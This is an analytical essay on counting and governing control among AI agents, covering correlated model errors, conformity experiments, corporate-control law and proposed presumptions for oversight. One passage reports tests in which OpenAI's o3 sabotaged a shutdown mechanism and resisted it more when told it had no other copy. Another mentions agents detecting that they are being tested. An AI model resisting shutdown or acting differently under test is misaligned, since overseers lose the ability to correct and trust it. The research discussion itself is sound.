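Whether a copy should take the other's choice into account is controversial. Under causal decision theory, which considers only a choice's effects, it should ignore the other's choice because neither choice causes the other. Under Armstrong's theory, agents should rely on a linking if believing it makes it true. For identical copies, "We will choose alike" meets this condition, but "We will choose differently" doesn't, because two copies that both believed it would still choose alike.

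However one settles that dispute, a link between two copies' choices isn't a hierarchy, because it holds equally in both directions and ranks neither copy above the other. Their choices match because the same process made both copies, so directly changing one would leave the other as it was. A hierarchy limit that cut every channel between the copies wouldn't stop their choices from matching.

Agents can also be linked for some decisions and not for others. Armstrong considers a variant in which each agent has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. The two agents can rely on making the same choice if the price is below about 67 pence or above about 72 pence, but not in between. An inspector might then count one actor at some prices and two at others.

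If neither copy controls the other, whoever made them may control both, depending on what that person can still change. An operator who writes the instructions for ten identical reviewers can usually get all ten to approve a payment, and could change the instructions if the reviewers reacted unexpectedly. This meets the causal view's definition of control, as long as the reviewers follow instructions on a range of matters.

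A developer that trains the shared model has broader influence but may find it harder to direct. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent's goals also depend on its instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, all of which are vague and can conflict. A developer could train a model to favour a certain supplier. But if the model has a flaw the developer doesn't know about, every copy may make the same mistake without anyone having steered them. In that case, the developer has influenced the copies without controlling them. An attacker who discovered the flaw could control them, even with no part in the training.

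### How many independent actors there are

For some purposes an inspector doesn't need to decide whether copies are one actor or ten, because a fraction will do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges a panel of language models is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n errors has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula for n_eff.

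Ten judges count as ten independent judges when ρ = 0 and as one when ρ = 1. Ten copies with ρ = 0.8 count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more copies hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation. Suppose instead that nine of ten reviewers always make the same errors and the tenth is independent of them. The average correlation is again 0.8, for which the formula gives 1.2. That seems about right for a majority vote, which the nine always win. But if a payment needs unanimous approval, the tenth reviewer is a second check, so an inspector should count two.

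The count also depends on which correlation is used. Ten competent reviewers would all refuse an obviously fraudulent payment, and their agreement would show only that they can recognise fraud. The formula is therefore more informative when applied to errors than to choices in general. In the summariser example, S's recommendations create a correlation of 0.49 between any two workers, so the three count as about 1.5, even if they come from three different companies. Once the inspector knows what S recommended, the remaining correlation is zero and they count as three. The formula does not distinguish a low count caused by a shared model from one caused by a summariser everyone listens to.

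If the workers are copies whose choices always match, S's effect on the team's decision falls from 0.868 to 0.7, because the other two no longer outvote a worker who ignores S. The probability that the team goes against S's recommendation rises from 0.028 to 0.1 when S recommends X, and from 0.104 to 0.2 when S recommends Y. The team now behaves like a single worker, so adding more copies wouldn't increase S's effect, although adding independent workers would.

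So S loses some of its influence, but the team is no safer, because anyone who can rewrite the workers' shared instructions can now change all three votes at once.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Using different models is a weaker remedy than it appears, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on data from Hugging Face and 71 on HELM, a collection of tests for language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face data and 60 per cent of the time on HELM. These rates were about double what the baselines predicted, or higher. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or a basic design. Two of Meta's Llama models, one probably built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions they both got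 wrong.

More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If that is still true, replacing a team's models with better ones could reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder for another agent on the team to catch.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine language models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. A second estimate, based on the whole pattern of correlations, gave 2.16, so assuming equal correlation made little difference to the result. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

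Confidence isn't much of a guide either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident about the wrong answers they shared on difficult science questions. All four models in the comparison got six of the 46 questions wrong. The sample was small and exploratory, with only 12 shared wrong answers in the main comparison, and the number of shared wrong answers wasn't statistically significantly higher than chance. A flawed question could also lead every model to the same "wrong" answer.

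Copies of one model may answer the same question differently each time, so an inspector has to test each of them repeatedly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. It discards the pairs in which both answers are right, then calculates the share of the rest in which both models give the same wrong answer. A pair with one right answer and one wrong answer lowers this score, which is appropriate when the second model is meant to catch the first one's errors. The Hugging Face and HELM figures leave such pairs out, so they don't measure how often a second model would have helped.

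These studies measured answers to test questions. Whether two models make the same mistakes in chemistry does not establish whether they have the same goals. A low effective number is therefore a good reason to doubt a second opinion, but poor evidence that the agents form a single actor.

### Agents that favour their own kind

Similar agents may also influence one another because they recognise that they are similar. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested this on 12 openly available models and nine sets of questions. They showed each model seven identical wrong answers, supposedly from other participants, and recorded how often it switched to the wrong answer from the one it had chosen alone.

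With no group labels, models did this in 13.3 per cent of trials. The rate rose to 16.7 per cent when labels placed the other participants in the model's own group, and fell to 7.6 per cent when labels placed the participants in a different group. The groups were AIs and humans, families of models, or simply "Blue" and "Green". In a similar experiment with people, conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent with members of their own group and fell to 8 per cent with members of another.

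A dissenter who gave the right answer could increase a model's conformity to a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. A dissenter from the model's own group barely changed the same majority's influence.

The evidence that models obey copies of themselves is weak. The rise in conformity for models of the same family, from 13.3 to 16.4 per cent, wasn't statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. The meaningless colours produced an equally large rise, so the models were responding at least partly to a label, which anyone could attach to any agent. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent and most of the group effects were no longer significant.

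Still, the experiment gives an inspector a reason to distinguish influence from a common cause, even among copies of the same model. If ten copies make the same mistake without seeing one another's output, the shared model explains it. But if the tenth makes the mistake only after seeing the other nine make it, and more readily because they are "its own kind", the nine have influenced it.

### How competition law counts firms

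Courts have faced a similar counting problem with companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, prohibits separate entities from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm can't make an agreement with itself, so a court has to decide how many firms there are before it can apply the rule. In *Copperweld* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns are a single enterprise for this purpose, because they have "a complete unity of interest".

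*American Needle* (2010) raised the opposite problem: whether the teams of the National Football League had become one entity by licensing their trademarks through a joint company since the 1960s. The Court ruled that the teams remained separate in this business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NFL, Member Teams Not a “Single Entity” Immune to Prosecution*. Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court* quotes the Court's reasoning that, to a hat maker, two teams are "potentially competing suppliers of valuable trademarks". The test is whether an agreement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking". As the law firm Dorsey (2019) explains, legal form didn't decide either case.

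This test applies fairly well to AI agents. Ten copies of a model that handle one company's invoices under the same instructions resemble a parent and its subsidiary. Two copies that negotiate a sale, one for the buyer and one for the seller, resemble two football teams, even if their weights are identical.

Once a court counts a parent company and its subsidiary as one enterprise, section 1 of the Sherman Act no longer applies to agreements between them. Likewise, a hierarchy limit that counted an orchestrator and its copies as one actor would not cover any orders the orchestrator gave them. Competition law partly makes up for this gap with section 2, which deals with monopolies and can apply to a single firm. A limit that counted AI copies as one actor would need a similar rule for the group's power over everyone else.

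### When copies disagree

On this view, copies of a model shouldn't be counted as one actor, because the model's weights don't determine what an agent built on it will try to do. Arbel and colleagues imagine two agents built on the same Claude model, one instructed to book its user a flight to Istanbul and the other to send the same user to Copenhagen. Each agent might be satisfied if the user got any flight, or they might fight over the booking. If the Istanbul agent holds the master key, it might let the other look up taxi prices but not buy a ticket. Anyone who counted the two as one actor would miss any conflict between them and any power one has over the other.

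Even exact copies can want incompatible things. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries, and so end up on opposite sides. Similarly, a copy that wants users to get help can leave the work to another copy, while one that wants to be the helper has a reason to compete for it. Armstrong also mentions a variant of his problem in which the two copies have directly opposed motives.

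Some evidence suggests that current models behave differently depending on whether they are told other copies exist. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. A change of wording is thin support for that inference, and such concern wouldn't make two copies with different instructions agree about anything else.

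Command can also matter between copies that agree. If the Manager and the Writer in the Leiden experiment had been copies of one model, the program would still have sent rejected drafts back to the Writer, because the Manager's right to reject work didn't depend on which model it ran on.

The right count depends on what the inspector wants to limit, so no single count works for every rule. Ten copies that work for one company under shared instructions count as ten possible recipients of orders. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as only about 1.2 independent reviewers. And if one employee can rewrite their instructions, all ten are under that one person's control.

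## The view that control must be judged case by case

If the right way to count actors depends on what a rule is for, perhaps no single formula for hierarchy will work either. The fifth view therefore uses no formula. A hierarchy limit would forbid agents from controlling important decisions without approval, and someone with the power to investigate would decide from all the facts whether an agent had done so.

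Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Anyone who knows the speed limit can drive just below it, however bad the weather. Likewise, if a rule allows two levels of command, a designer can formally keep to two while letting one agent steer the rest through advice. The rule's author can close that loophole only after someone has found it, but an investigator applying a standard can deal with an arrangement nobody foresaw.

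Company law has faced this problem for more than a century, because a shareholder with far less than half the votes can sometimes run a company. When the US Congress began in 1956 to regulate companies that control banks, it used two exact tests: whether a company held at least 25 per cent of a bank's voting shares, and whether it controlled the election of most of the bank's directors. In 1970 it added a third test, whether the company had a "controlling influence". The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) explains that Congress was worried about investors who stayed below both thresholds but could still direct a bank's management.

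### How the law defines control

US securities regulation, as reproduced in the legal database Casemine, defines control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of another party, whether it comes from voting shares, a contract or anything else. The US definition for foreign investment, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control*, covers power "whether or not exercised" and includes informal arrangements to act together.

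The European Union reviews large mergers and takeovers that cause a lasting change of control. An investor has control if its rights, contracts or other means, alone or together, give it the "possibility of exercising decisive influence", as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711* puts it. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains this as the ability to impose or block decisions. Under an older European Commission notice, since replaced (reproduced by the legal database Lexploria), a supplier could in exceptional cases gain control of a company that depended on it through a very important long-term contract, if the two also had structural links.

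British companies must identify the people who control them. Three of the tests for control concern shares, votes and the right to appoint directors. A person meets a fourth by having the right to exercise "significant influence or control" or by actually exercising it. The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) links control with the ability to direct a company's activities, and significant influence with the ability to ensure that the company generally does what the person wants. One example is a founder who has sold most of their shares but whose voting recommendations the majority shareholders "always or almost always" follow.

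That founder's position is close to S's. If S recommends each plan half the time, the team follows its recommendation in (0.972 + 0.896)/2, or about 93 per cent, of cases, which an investigator could reasonably call "almost always". The guidance exempts lawyers, accountants and other professional advisers, unless their role differs materially from the usual one or is one of several ways in which they can exercise influence. S could claim to be only an adviser, but its role differs from the usual one because no other agent reads the reports, just as an accountant's would if clients couldn't see their own accounts.

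### An 11 per cent shareholder

Courts that apply tests of this kind weigh many facts together. Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, calls this the functional approach and traces it to 1912, when the US Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled another company in which it held 37.5 per cent of the stock, and later 46 per cent. The justices also considered that Union Pacific had bought the stock to gain control and that its president had become president of the other company.

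In 1938 a Delaware judge found that Charles Guth, the president of Loft, controlled the company, although he probably owned only about 11 per cent of it. The judge relied on Guth's position and forceful personality, and doubted that more than two directors would have dared to question him. He didn't mention Guth's shareholding. A cap on shares or formal powers would not have identified Guth on the judge's grounds.

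From 2006, some Delaware judges turned to a more formal approach. They required influence comparable to a majority shareholder's, including the ability to punish directors who disobeyed. In a 2013 case, a judge dismissed without a trial the claim that a private equity firm with 27.7 per cent of the votes and two of the ten board seats had control. The formal approach appealed to critics who thought too many weak lawsuits were surviving, because it allowed such early dismissals. A judge who must weigh all the facts can rarely dismiss a claim before hearing the evidence.

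In 2025 Delaware's legislature adopted a formal definition that requires at least one-third of the voting power. Under it, Guth would no longer count as a controlling stockholder. Laster, a Delaware judge who has decided cases on functional grounds, considers the formal approach a recent departure. He surveyed American statutes that use control for similar purposes and found that all of them take a functional approach, although many add numerical presumptions. His choice of which purposes count as similar may have affected this result, but the survey shows that legislators have often combined a functional standard with numerical presumptions.

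### How the Federal Reserve combines rules and judgement

The Federal Reserve, which supervises American banks, adopted one such combination in 2020. An investor with 25 per cent or more of any class of voting shares controls the company by statute. Below that level, the Federal Reserve considers the investor's shares together with its other ties to the company. The table gives examples from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021).

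| Voting shares | The Board presumes control if the investor also has, for example |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | A quarter of the seats on the company's board, an employee serving as its chief executive, or business with it worth 10% of its yearly revenue or expenses |
| 10% or more | More than a quarter of the seats on a committee that can bind the company, or business with it that is worth 5% or is not on market terms |
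| 15% or more | A representative who chairs its board, an employee among its senior managers, or business with it worth 2% |

Suppose an investor owns 9 per cent of a company's voting shares, accounts for 8 per cent of its revenue and has no other ties to it. The Board presumes that the investor doesn't have control, because it owns less than 10 per cent of the shares and triggers none of the presumptions of control. If it buys another 1 per cent, the limit on its share of the company's revenue falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and the Board presumes control. If an investor owns 12 per cent of the shares and accounts for 4 per cent of the revenue, neither presumption applies, so the Board decides the case on its facts.

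Evidence can rebut either presumption. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* (2023), if the Board makes a preliminary finding of control, the investor normally has 30 days to propose a way of ending the relationship, apply for permission to keep it, or contest the finding. If important facts are in dispute, the Board holds a hearing or similar proceeding before it decides. It can also find control based on facts that no presumption covers.

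Most of the triggers are structural, such as shareholdings, board seats and revenue, which an official can find in a company's records without watching how it makes decisions. Business on unusual terms is an exception, because if a company sells to its investor more cheaply than to anyone else, the investor may already be using its influence. The final question, whether the investor has a controlling influence, isn't structural either. But the Board doesn't require proof that the investor always gets its way, or even that it has used its influence.

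The final rule also narrowed the test for business ties. The proposal would have counted business that was important to either party. The Federal Reserve reasoned that investors have a motive to influence companies they depend on and the means to influence companies that depend on them. The final rule measures business ties only against the company's revenue and expenses, so a motive alone doesn't trigger the presumption.

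The Board rarely holds formal proceedings. The law firm Goodwin (2020) explains that investors tend to treat the presumptions as exact limits, arrange their deals to avoid them and consult the Federal Reserve's staff. The Federal Reserve has also indicated that it generally doesn't expect to find control unless an investor triggers a presumption. So a standard that Congress added because exact thresholds were too easy to avoid now works largely through a more detailed set of thresholds. The Board still has discretion, however, so an investor with an unusual arrangement can't be sure that avoiding every presumption will prevent a finding of control.

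### Presumptions for a group of agents

A hierarchy limit for AI agents could copy this design. The illustrative version below covers a group of agents that make a decision together, and each presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever operates them.

| Fact that creates a presumption | Presumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| *Command link:* one agent can give binding instructions to most of the deciders | That agent controls the decision | The deciders refuse bad instructions planted by an inspector, and the software doesn't enforce them anyway |
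| *Read access:* only one agent can read a source that most of the deciders rely on | That agent controls the decision | Changing its reports rarely changes the decision |
| *Shared model:* most of the deciders run on one model with the same instructions | Whoever can rewrite the instructions controls the decision | The deciders often catch one another's errors and resist harmful changes to their instructions |

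Weaker ties could count in combination, as they do in the Federal Reserve's rule. An agent that is the sole reader of half the sources might be presumed to have control only if it can also reject some of the deciders' work.

The presumption about read access needs more care than the legal analogy suggests. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, a right to receive ordinary financial reports or to be consulted regularly doesn't count as a contractual limit on a company's discretion. An investor who reads the same reports as everyone else has little power over what the other readers think, so the illustration applies only to a sole reader such as S.

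In the summariser example, the rule would presume that S controls the decision. Suppose the operator can rebut this by showing that changing S's recommendation shifts the probability of choosing X by less than 0.2. The original team fails, since the shift is 0.868. The operator might then let worker A read the reports and vote for the plan they favour, while B and C respond to S as before:

- If the reports favour Y, A votes for Y, and X needs the votes of both B and C. The probability of that is 0.81 if S recommends X, as before, and 0.2² = 0.04 if it recommends Y, a shift of 0.77.
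- If the reports favour X, A votes for X, and X loses only if both B and C choose Y. The probability that X wins is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 if S recommends X and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if it recommends Y, a shift of 0.63.

So one informed worker isn't enough to rebut the presumption about S. If B reads the reports too, the shift is zero, which would rebut it. However, if A and B are copies of one model with the same instructions, the presumption about shared models would apply to whoever wrote those instructions.

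An operator could aim for a shift of 0.19, but unlike a simple cap, that figure wouldn't be enough to determine whether S had control. If S passed every test and later lied to get its way on a decision, an investigator could still find that S had controlled that decision.

The burden of proof is on the operator because the operator has the agents, their logs and the means to test them. An outside inspector would have to obtain all of these before proving anything. The drawback is that a small operator may have to pay for tests even if its team is harmless.

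### The governance graph

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of Tomašev and colleagues to propose a different way to govern groups of agents. The points in its governance graph represent an agent's possible legal standings, though the graph is easy to confuse with a map of who commands whom. In one version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended, and arrows show how it can move between these standings. Each standing determines which actions the agent may take.

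A public document called the manifest sets out the rules in a form that software can read. Each rule specifies whom it governs, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. A program called the Oracle checks the agents' actions and messages against the manifest. A second program, the Controller, imposes the sanctions. Neither program needs information about the internal workings of an agent's model.

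If breaking a rule gains an agent at most Δu and always brings a sanction S, an agent that cares only about its payoff will comply when S > Δu. But real monitors miss some violations. If they catch only a fraction q, the expected sanction is qS, so S must exceed Δu/q. If they catch one violation in four, for example, the sanction must be more than four times the gain. A sanction that large would also make every false accusation more harmful, which is a serious problem when the offence is as hard to define as control.

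Pierucci and colleagues recognise a trade-off between simplicity and fairness. A graph with only two standings, active and suspended, needs about three settings and is easy to understand, but it treats a minor lapse like a serious offence. Cautious agents may then avoid legitimate behaviour, while aggressive ones may accept occasional suspensions as part of doing business. A graph with four standings can distinguish more cases, but someone has to choose at least 18 settings for it.

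A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), applies the scheme to agents that might collude in a market. The software that enforces the manifest can do only what the manifest declares, and it records every action in a permanent log that others can check. Agents and operators therefore have clear notice of the rules, and the enforcer cannot invent an offence afterwards. But the enforcer also has no power to act against an arrangement that nobody anticipated, and that power is essential on the fifth view.

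The two designs could work together. The manifest could contain the presumptions, the Oracle could detect that an agent had become the sole reader of a source, and the Controller could restrict that agent until someone had tested its influence. A human investigator or panel could still find control on other grounds. Software would then handle the routine cases, while people who could explain and defend their judgement would decide the difficult ones.

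### Can investigators keep up?

The analogy with company law is weakest on speed. The Federal Reserve gives an investor 30 days to respond, while OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved their mathematical problem in a few days. An investigation that begins after the agents have acted may establish who was responsible but is unlikely to prevent harm.

To allow for slow investigations, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) requires companies to notify the Commission of a large merger beforehand and generally to wait for its decision before completing it. Operators could likewise have to wait for approval before giving one agent a veto over others or making it the sole reader of an important source. They couldn't wait every time an agent became influential, since the leader in the box-pushing experiment changed within a few dozen steps. The regulation covers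 only lasting changes of control, and a similar limit could exclude such brief shifts, although for agents an inspector might measure duration in decisions rather than months.

Operators can also delete agents, which companies can't do to their shareholders. Suspending an agent has little effect if the operator can start a fresh copy with a clean record. The Federal Reserve's rule partly addresses a similar problem by generally presuming that an investor still controls a company if it did so within the past two years and still holds at least 15 per cent of a class of the company's voting shares. A rule for agents could similarly transfer an agent's record to any replacement with the same model, instructions and access. The operator would have to keep that record, since the agent may be deleted.

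In other respects, agents are much easier to investigate than companies. The judge in Guth's case had to guess whether the directors would have opposed him. If they had been AI agents with saved logs, an investigator could have restored the state of a meeting, reversed Guth's recommendation and rerun the meeting as many times as necessary. This would show directly whether his recommendation changed their decisions. It works only if the operator has kept each agent's model, context and tools, and if the agents don't notice that they are in a test. A replay also can't reliably reproduce the responses of outside parties. For example, a supplier that replied to the first message might answer differently now, or not at all.

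Somebody must also have the authority to demand these records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "singular governance", in which one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the systems they run on. That organisation can easily collect the evidence, but it would be judging its own agents. If the agents belong to several companies, each company may hold only part of the record, and an outside regulator would need authority over every company.

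An AI investigator could work at the agents' speed, but the vaguer the standard it applied, the more formal authority it would have over all the other agents. It would be safer to let the investigator pause an action and collect evidence, and to leave the final decision to people.

### What vague rules cost

Unclear rules are a burden even for honest operators, who can't tell whether they are complying. The National Law Review's *Will Recent Clarification of Control in Regulation Y Translate to Regulation W?* reports that before the 2020 rule, Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, joked that understanding the Fed's approach to control took "a long apprenticeship in the subtle hermeneutics of Federal Reserve lore". Investors also negotiated individual promises to remain passive. In *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations*, the law firm Morrison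 Foerster expected these to become unnecessary in most cases. According to Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive*, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell argued that clearer rules would make it easier for banks to raise capital.

Some commenters on the proposal for clearer rules thought that its thresholds were too low and would discourage investment in young technology companies. Others feared that it would let investors gain more influence over banks without coming under regulation, and wanted the Federal Reserve to keep judging each case on its facts.

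A vague rule about control among AI agents would mainly burden careful operators. An operator who isn't sure whether a good summariser "controls" its team might remove it, or pay for every worker to read every document. A reckless operator might keep the summariser and gamble that nobody investigates. The rule would then slow honest teams without doing much about dangerous ones.

Presumptions in the operator's favour would ease this problem. For example, the rule could require investigators to presume that nobody controls a team if at least two separately built agents read every source, no agent can reject another's work, and no one party can rewrite most of the agents' instructions. In doubtful cases, operators could use a procedure like one in American securities registration. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclaimer of control* lets a company registering securities deny that control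 exists if the question is open to reasonable doubt, but requires it to disclose the important facts. An operator who did the same would give the investigator the evidence at the start and wouldn't have to guess the outcome before using the team.

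## Whether agents follow leaders who have no right to command

If agents seldom followed anyone who couldn't give them orders, a cap on command links would be nearly enough. An operator would have little need for presumptions, tests or disclosures, and the other four views would mostly add expense. But if agents readily follow leaders whom nobody has appointed, a team could comply with the cap and still have a leader.

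### Unappointed leaders among people

Around 1970, many women's liberation groups in the United States refused to have leaders or formal rules, which they associated with domination. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, the activist and political scientist Jo Freeman argued that these groups got leaders anyway. Friends talked outside meetings, listened to one another more than to other members, and settled matters before the rest of the group had discussed them. Because the group denied having leaders, nobody could ask how these friends had gained their position or vote them out. Freeman wanted groups to delegate tasks openly, rotate them and share information widely. If she was right, banning formal authority can make control worse, because it leaves the informal leaders in place and removes the means of holding them to account.

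Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* that the lack of structure Freeman criticized was a strength. She argued that small groups of friends let women take part as individuals, while formal structures would bring back the kind of politics the women had left. Freeman also relied mainly on her own observations, which can't establish how often unstructured groups develop elites.

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a few people end up in charge of every large organisation, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. He based this largely on Germany's Social Democrats, whose rules placed members above officials. But a large party needed full-time officials, who acquired skills that members lacked, ran the newspapers and became hard to replace. Most members had little time for party business and were grateful to anyone who did it. Critics often cite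 the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described how two parties inside the union regularly replaced each other in office. They considered the union unusual, but even one lasting exception means that Michels's law doesn't hold for every large organisation.

Neither account obviously applies to AI agents. Copies of one model have the same skills, don't get bored and have no existing friendships. But agents see one another's titles, and they may have a record of whom others followed. Researchers have tested whether this information is enough to create a leader.

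### What a title adds

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, paired an agent called "General Public" with one that had a title. The two alternated for 12 turns, discussing which of two texts was better, and the researchers asked each agent for its verdict outside the conversation. They chose a task with no definite right answer so that the agents wouldn't agree just because one of them had found the answer.

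The titles represented three kinds of power distinguished by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven. Judge, Foreman and Management stood for legitimate power, which comes from holding a position. Supervisor, Leader and Mentor stood for referent power, which comes from respect or personal appeal. Specialist, Expert and Attorney stood for expert power. No title gave an agent any rights, so even the Judge had no formal authority over the other agent.

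Choi and colleagues measured how often the untitled agent's verdict matched the one the titled agent gave after first speaking. The table shows how much this agreement rose, in percentage points, from the first turn, before the titled agent had spoken, to the fourth. Each figure is an average of the published results for three titles. FairEval and Topical-Chat are the two sets of texts.

| Kind of title | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
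|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Referent | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expert | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that referent and expert titles carry more influence than legitimate ones. The figures support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, where the differences are small and, on Topical-Chat, reversed. DeepSeek R1's agents often reached complete agreement, which may have left too little room for a difference between titles to appear. Classing Supervisor as referent is also odd, because supervisors usually have a right to give instructions, but moving it to the legitimate group would still leave that group last for GPT-4o.

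In a second experiment, the researchers took conversations between two untitled agents and changed only the second agent's name. When GPT-4o discussed the FairEval texts, the first agent's opening verdict matched the second agent's in 91.3 per cent of cases if neither had a title. The figure fell to 65.0 per cent if the second agent was called an Expert and 53.8 per cent if it was called a Judge. Choi and colleagues infer that a title mainly affects the agent that holds it, which keeps to its own verdict while the untitled agent gives way.

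If so, a designer could reduce this influence by removing titles from the prompts, and an inspector could easily check that they were gone. However, the explanation doesn't fit every case. With DeepSeek R1 on Topical-Chat, titled agents matched the first speaker about as often as untitled ones did. The untitled GPT-4o agents also converged as they discussed the FairEval texts, from 91.3 to 98.8 per cent agreement, a larger rise than most titles produced when the conversation was held constant. Some of the movement in the first experiment may therefore occur in any conversation, with or without titles.

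Taking a position seems to matter more than having a title. GPT-4o agents with titles rated the two texts equally in 12 to 45 per cent of cases. In those cases, the other agent didn't follow them, and agreement fell by more than 30 points on average.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the effect of a title with that of a majority. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw answers from six invented peers, and then answered again. When three peers were right and the other three each chose a different wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct answer in 15.6 per cent of cases. When all six peers chose the same wrong answer, they did so in 62.9 per cent. Unanimity had a smaller effect when the peers were right, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

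Calling one peer a "team leader", "research director" or something similar had a much smaller effect. The models abandoned 5.0 percentage points more of their correct answers when the peers were split, and 2.1 points more when the peers all gave the same wrong answer. Differences between models were far larger. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, they misled Qwen2.5-7B on 95.5 per cent of the questions it had first got right, but Gemma-2-9B on only 18.4 per cent.

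Giving titles to five peers instead of one had a larger effect, increasing how often models switched to the titled peers' answer by nearly 30 points. But all the titled peers gave one answer and all the untitled peers gave another, so each additional title also added a vote for the titled peers' answer. The test therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the titles and how much came from the number of peers who agreed.

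Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the share misled by unanimous wrong peers from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, but it also made them less likely to accept a correct answer from their peers. An operator who wants agents to resist a bad leader may therefore make them less receptive to good advice.

### Rules with and without authority behind them

A leader may also influence a group through a rule that members are reluctant to question. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) ran 100 scenarios on each of eight models. In each scenario, 20 agents discussed a rule, such as a return to the office. Sixteen were told in their prompts that they privately opposed the rule, and four that they supported it. The authority behind the rule varied over five levels, from a casual mention by a few people to an order from a chief executive or a government.

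On average across the models, between 80 and 88 per cent of the private opponents did not oppose the rule in public at each level of authority. This conformity was highest at the weakest level and lowest at the next one up. The difference between levels was statistically significant across all 800 discussions (p = 0.005), but six of the eight models showed no significant difference individually. Conformity varied more between models, from 64 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 94 per cent for Kimi-K2.7.

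These percentages exaggerate obedience in one respect, because a keyword search counted neutral remarks as conformity, even though an agent that changes the subject hasn't accepted the rule. The prompts also told opponents to fit in and described the rule as popular. When YS removed both statements, conformity still ranged from 52 to 92 per cent, so the statements explain only part of the conformity.

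The comparison between levels matters most for a hierarchy limit. If a casual remark silences agents about as well as an order from the top, removing the right to issue the order may not make them speak up. But every scenario gave the rule some backing, so YS's results don't show how agents would behave if nobody endorsed it. The results also concern only what agents were willing to say, and an agent that keeps quiet in a meeting might still refuse to carry out the rule.

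### A reputation for being followed

Freeman's informal leaders had no titles, but other members already listened to them. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. Six models each took part in an imaginary vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. In the prompt, the researchers gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that somebody else preferred the other.

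In some runs the prompt also included a record of two earlier meetings in which agent_57 had spoken first, several other agents had agreed with it, and its proposals had won by 15 votes to 4 and by 16 to 3. Agent_57 had no title, no claim to expertise and no right to instruct anyone, but four of the six models were more likely to vote against their own preference when it favoured the other fruit than when a speaker who wasn't in the record did.

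The influence sometimes spread to agents who resembled agent_57. When the record mentioned that agent_57 wore a green shirt, three models followed a stranger in green more than a stranger in yellow. One model did the reverse, and two never followed either stranger.

Bito and colleagues compared models' votes in secret and public ballots to distinguish *informational conformity*, in which a model follows others because they may be right, from *normative conformity*, in which it follows them to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. Four of the six models conformed to their peers more often when the ballot was public. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review or that it would keep working with the same people.

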